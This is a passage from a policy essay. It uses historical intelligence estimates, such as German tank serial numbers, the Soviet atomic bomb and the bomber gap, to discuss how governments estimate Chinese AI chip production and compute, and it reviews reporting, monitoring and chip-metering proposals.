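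The embassy group also made large mistakes. It could not work out the numbering of complete V-1 flying bombs, so it counted their components and estimated that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Germany had probably finished no more than 6,000, because it had run short of sheet metal. The analysts noticed that their estimate didn't fit the number of launches, but they couldn't explain why.

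Yet the same kind of reasoning had worked for the Panther tank. From the mould numbers on the wheel tyres of two captured Panthers, the group estimated how many tyres the moulds could produce, and from that an output of 270 tanks in February 1944. The actual number was 276. Both calculations assumed that Germany would turn its parts into finished weapons, but it never built a bomb.

The group also undercounted some categories of equipment. Its estimates of assault guns (cannon mounted on tank chassis) were 71% too low for 1942 because the people collecting markings in the field preferred to look at tanks. Another set of estimates, based on the guns themselves, was at the right level, but the group did not adopt it.

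Analysts could make almost exactly the same mistake with AI chips as with the V-1. If they count Huawei's logic dies when the company is short of high-bandwidth memory, they are counting parts that can't all be assembled into finished processors. The success with tanks is harder to repeat. If Huawei numbered its processors in one sequence, a random sample of 25 would be enough to estimate the total with a typical error of about 4%. But no army is capturing Chinese servers, the chips that reach foreign laboratories aren't a random sample, and Huawei could easily scramble its serial numbers.

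### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 1 July 1949 a committee of American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could build an atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably would by mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had repeated the mid-1953 date five days before the test. It did so again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

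Further analysis made the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb less accurate. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the agency's first estimate, in October 1946, gave a range of 1950 to 1953, and that its analysts then moved towards the later end. They had almost no direct evidence about Soviet nuclear sites, so they relied on the supply of uranium ore, which they thought they could measure. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of nuclear equipment, and CIA analysts assumed that the restrictions were working.

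US analysts did not know that the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Ural Mountains. In a covering note for the July 1949 estimate, a State Department official put Soviet supply at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, over 80% of it from outside the country. He expected the deposits in Saxony, in eastern Germany, to run out in about a year, but mines there and in neighbouring Thuringia went on producing until 1990.

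The CIA also had evidence that its uranium figures were too low. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use on such a scale except in making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs supported the source's account. The analysts calculated that this much uranium could supply two large reactors. But they relied on their estimate of Soviet ore supplies, which had weaker evidence behind it, and concluded that the Soviets didn't have enough ore to be running such a programme.

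Uranium was also the wrong quantity for predicting the date of the first Soviet bomb. A first bomb needs only a small part of the uranium that American officials already believed the Soviets had, so a shortage would mainly limit how many bombs could follow. Atomic Archive's text of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that after the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in 1948, it raised its forecast of the bomb stockpile but did not change its predicted date for the first bomb.

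American experience would have predicted the Soviet timetable well from the right starting point, though Steury thinks it was a poor guide. The United States took a little over 31 months to go from its first reactor in December 1942 to its first nuclear test in July 1945. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the same interval from that date ends in early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. The close match is partly luck, since the Soviets had stolen American designs and faced problems of their own. But the CIA didn't know the reactor was running. In June 1947 it assumed the Soviets had at best just reached that stage and made January 1950 the earliest possible date. The further delay to 1953 came from its assumptions about ore and export controls.

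Analysts of Chinese AI face the same risk of missing a source of supply. The dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through shell companies were one such source, and any memory stacks still crossing the border would be another. If a Chinese laboratory released a model that the known chips could not have trained, an analyst would have to decide whether to question the model's origins or the chip count. The calcium case is a reason not to assume the count is right.

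A country's supply of fissile material limits the size of its nuclear stockpile more than its ability to build a first bomb. Similarly, a country's total compute limits how many users it can serve and how many projects it can run at once. It limits a single training run less, because a government that cared enough could give one laboratory a large share of the national supply.

### The bomber gap

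At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force appears to have flown the same ten Bison heavy bombers past spectators in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some aircraft are always out of service, analysts assumed that the Soviets might own as many as 40, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*.

The larger error was about future production. American analysts expected the Soviet leaders to want many bombers and assumed that factories would mass-produce them. In a March 1956 estimate, they described forces that the Soviet Union "could acquire" by 1959. They thought it probably would, but warned that they could not be confident. This warning was easy to overlook once the forecast reached Congress and the newspapers.

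Later in 1956 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 90 Bison and 130 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1957. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) put the numbers in service that May at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, about a third of the forecast. The CIA's analysts now also doubted a forecast of about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son, records that the estimate for 1959 fell within a year from 250–450 bombers to 100–150. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all.

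A large factory could have very low output. In October 1957 the CIA measured the Moscow plant that made the Bison, using German aerial photographs from 1942 and later ground photographs. CIA's *Estimated Floorspace of Moscow/Fili Airframe Plant No. 23* (1957) gives at least 2.8 million square feet, making it one of the five largest aircraft plants in the country. In 1960 the CIA estimated that the plant was making slightly fewer than two Bisons a month. The 1957 study came too late to have caused the high forecasts, but it shows that floor space would have been a poor guide to output. The analysts also had no information about the layout of the assembly hall and had to guess the purpose of three new buildings.

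More direct evidence corrected the forecast. The CIA lowered its count to at most 27 Bisons built by the end of 1955, citing the small number that observers had seen at the plant. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them.

The Soviet aircraft industry was building medium bombers, which could not reach most of the United States and return, and the CIA thought there might soon be well over 700 of them. By the late 1950s Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on missiles. American analysts had been roughly right that the country could build heavy bombers but wrong about what its leaders wanted.

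The mistake also affected American production. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reports that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the B-52 bomber from 17 a month to 20, then cut it to 15 after concluding that intelligence had overestimated Soviet output.

The American officials who thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 may have made the same mistake, since SMIC also uses its advanced lines for phone processors. Publicity can mislead analysts too. According to Somala and Bye, Huawei presented a faster version of its chip roadmap at its annual conference in September 2026. Published specifications are more informative than a fly-past, and customers will eventually test the chips, but Huawei has reasons to want to look strong to investors, Chinese officials and Washington.

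Estimates can also be too low, because low output today is weak evidence of what a country could produce in an emergency. Soviet leaders could have ordered more bombers from the same plant, and Chinese leaders could tell SMIC to make more AI chips and fewer phone processors.

### The 7-nanometre chip in Huawei's phone

On 29 August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without saying who had made its processor. The phone's speeds suggested an advanced chip. TechInsights took one of the phones apart for Bloomberg and found the Kirin 9000S, a Huawei processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. It also found memory from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped doing business with Huawei after the United States imposed restrictions.

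American officials do not appear to have published a forecast of when SMIC would reach this stage, so their expectations have to be inferred from the rules they wrote. The October 2022 controls restricted equipment for making logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, to hold Chinese factories at about that level. Officials had a warning in July 2022, when TechInsights reported finding a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a cryptocurrency-mining machine. But such a chip is small and simple, and many specialists doubted that SMIC could mass-produce something as complicated as a phone processor without EUV machines.

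Three weeks after the launch, Raimondo told a House committee that the news had upset her, but that the government had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. In April 2024 she told CBS that the chip was years behind American ones and that this showed the controls were working.

Her first statement was defensible at the time, because a teardown shows how a factory made a chip but not how many it can make. It was no longer true by the end of 2024, when SMIC was reportedly making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres. If each wafer held 600 phone processors and half of them worked, that would yield 6 million working processors a month. In her second statement, she compared the chip with the best American products. That is a fair way to judge whether China has caught up, but not whether the controls had stopped SMIC where officials intended, which they hadn't.

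TSMC had made its own first 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines in 2018, so the process was already known, but it looked too expensive to be practical. If SMIC spent twice as much on each wafer as TSMC and got half as many working chips from it, each chip would cost four times as much, and no phone company with a choice would buy it. Huawei could not buy from TSMC, however, and the Chinese government was willing to subsidise its suppliers.

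This error applies to AI chips more directly than any of the others, because the companies are the same and the incentives haven't changed. Analysts have arguably repeated it with memory, since Huawei's 950PR seems to use a slower type that they had dismissed. When specialists say that a Chinese company can't use some method, governments need to know whether the specialists mean that it would fail or that it would be expensive.

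Past estimates have erred in both directions, so no simple correction would fix them. Conventional intelligence estimates of German tank production were far too high, as were American agencies' estimates of Soviet bombers. But American agencies underestimated the Soviet bomb programme and probably SMIC. Doubling every estimate to be safe would have made the overestimate of Soviet bombers even larger. American officials have already both overestimated and underestimated Huawei's output.

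### What analysts lack, and who has it

Allied analysts needed captured tanks to estimate German tank production because Germany kept its output secret. For AI hardware, companies in friendly countries have much of the missing information.

| Missing information | Who has it | Estimate it would improve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC's yield and how it divides its wafers | SMIC, Huawei and Chinese officials | Chinese production |
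| Where exported chips are now | Data centre owners and, in part, resellers | Smuggling |
| How much compute each foreign customer rents | Cloud companies | Rented compute |
| The share of chips used to develop models | AI laboratories | China's expected lag |
| The size and location of American clusters | Cloud companies and AI laboratories | The ratio between the two countries |

President Biden's 2023 executive order would have given the US government some of this. Besides the reports on large training runs, it required companies to report big computing clusters, including where they were and how much computing power they had. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with links between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's peak speeds, that comes to:

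- 16-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 101,000 H100s
- 8-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 51,000 H100s

Very few sites were that large in 2023, but many more would qualify now. The order also called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, which could have helped reduce the largest uncertainty in estimates of China's compute. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports on large models and clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule.

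The reports covered American companies, so they would have improved the American side of a comparison with China but revealed nothing about SMIC's output. Ansari notes that the American and European rules both relied on companies' own figures, while Britain relied on voluntary cooperation. None of the three had an independent technical way to check a reported total or detect an omitted training run.

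Export enforcement could provide some checks, but its capacity is small. BIS had about $191 million for all its work in fiscal 2025, enough to buy roughly 7,600 H200s at $25,000 each. If each of its six export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia could visit two sites a week, they would reach about 600 a year. Those visits would have to cover chips, machine tools, aircraft parts and every other controlled product.

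Governments therefore rely on private trackers and on the companies they regulate. Epoch AI has no power to demand records, but it can publish its calculations, which an intelligence agency usually can't. Somala and Bye link to the calculation behind their estimate of Huawei's output, so a critic can change an assumption and see how the total changes. Trackers can also be right when officials are wrong, as SemiAnalysis was about Huawei's 2025 output.

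Trackers share many of their sources, so agreement between them is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. The organizations that run trackers also have no obligation to keep publishing. A research institute can lose its funding or move on to another subject, and a commercial firm may put its best data behind a subscription.

### The Office of Net Assessment

Even if the figures for both countries were complete, someone would have to compare them. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment had made such comparisons since 1973, studying long-term competition between the United States and its rivals. It was outside the intelligence agencies, so it could press disagreements that their own analysts might have dropped. Andrew Marshall, who led the office until 2015, argued in the 1970s that the CIA was underestimating how much of the Soviet economy went to the military, and in 1976 the CIA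 roughly doubled its figure.

On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and its staff reassigned. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with his priorities. The announcement did not say when a new office would open or whether it would study AI hardware.

The AI Action Plan's net assessments and the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI may cover parts of the subject. But the committee's legal mandate ends in December 2027, while Marshall's office could study one question for decades.

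It is hard to judge how much the office's closure weakened estimates of computing power. Most of its work was secret, and no public evidence shows that it was counting AI chips. Critics in Congress complained that it spent money on outside studies with little connection to net assessment. A smaller office with one permanent task, such as comparing earlier forecasts of Chinese chip production with later evidence, might be more useful for these estimates than the old one was.

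### Proposals and objections

Cloud companies could easily report more. Ansari points out that they already record the type of chips each customer uses, the hours of use and the power drawn for billing. A government could ask how much computing power customers from each country rent in total, without seeing any data or code. Under one proposal, a provider would issue warnings as a customer approached a threshold. But a customer could avoid a threshold of 100 units by renting 40 from each of three companies, so someone would have to combine the companies' records.

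Software can also help to identify AI training. In one test, classifiers recognised it with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That figure is less impressive if most of the work in a data centre is something else. Suppose 100 of 2,000 large jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

- Training jobs it flags: 100 × 95% = 95
- Other jobs it flags: 1,900 × 5% = 95

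Half of the alarms would be false. Nobody has shown how well the method works when users deliberately disguise what they are doing.

Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade. One design uses 10,000 small security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, which together equal at most 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. The main drawback is how long the meters would take to deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips would have them. If work began in January 2027, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Foreign buyers might also refuse them, given that China's regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

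Commercial confidentiality is a serious objection when so few companies own most of the chips. Statistical agencies normally protect businesses by publishing only totals. But if two companies owned all the large clusters in a region and the government published a total of 900,000 chips, the one with 500,000 would know that its competitor had 400,000. The government could keep the reports secret, but a list of the country's largest AI sites would still be valuable to spies and saboteurs.

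Secrecy also makes corrected estimates harder to defend. In November 1956 the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for the Soviet Bison bomber, based on U-2 photographs. It couldn't reveal their source, and the argument over Soviet bombers continued. An agency that lowered its estimate of Huawei's output today because of a secret source would have the same trouble persuading people who preferred the old number.

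None of the reporting proposals would reveal much about chips that SMIC makes and Chinese companies use in China. To study those chips, governments could copy the methods of the embassy group, which gave collectors forms for 40 to 50 groups of markings on each type of equipment, with photographs showing where to look. Buying 25 Ascend chips at about $8,000 each would cost $200,000, plus the laboratory work. Even if Huawei had scrambled the serial numbers, buying a new batch every few months could show when the company stopped using TSMC's dies and started using Chinese memory.
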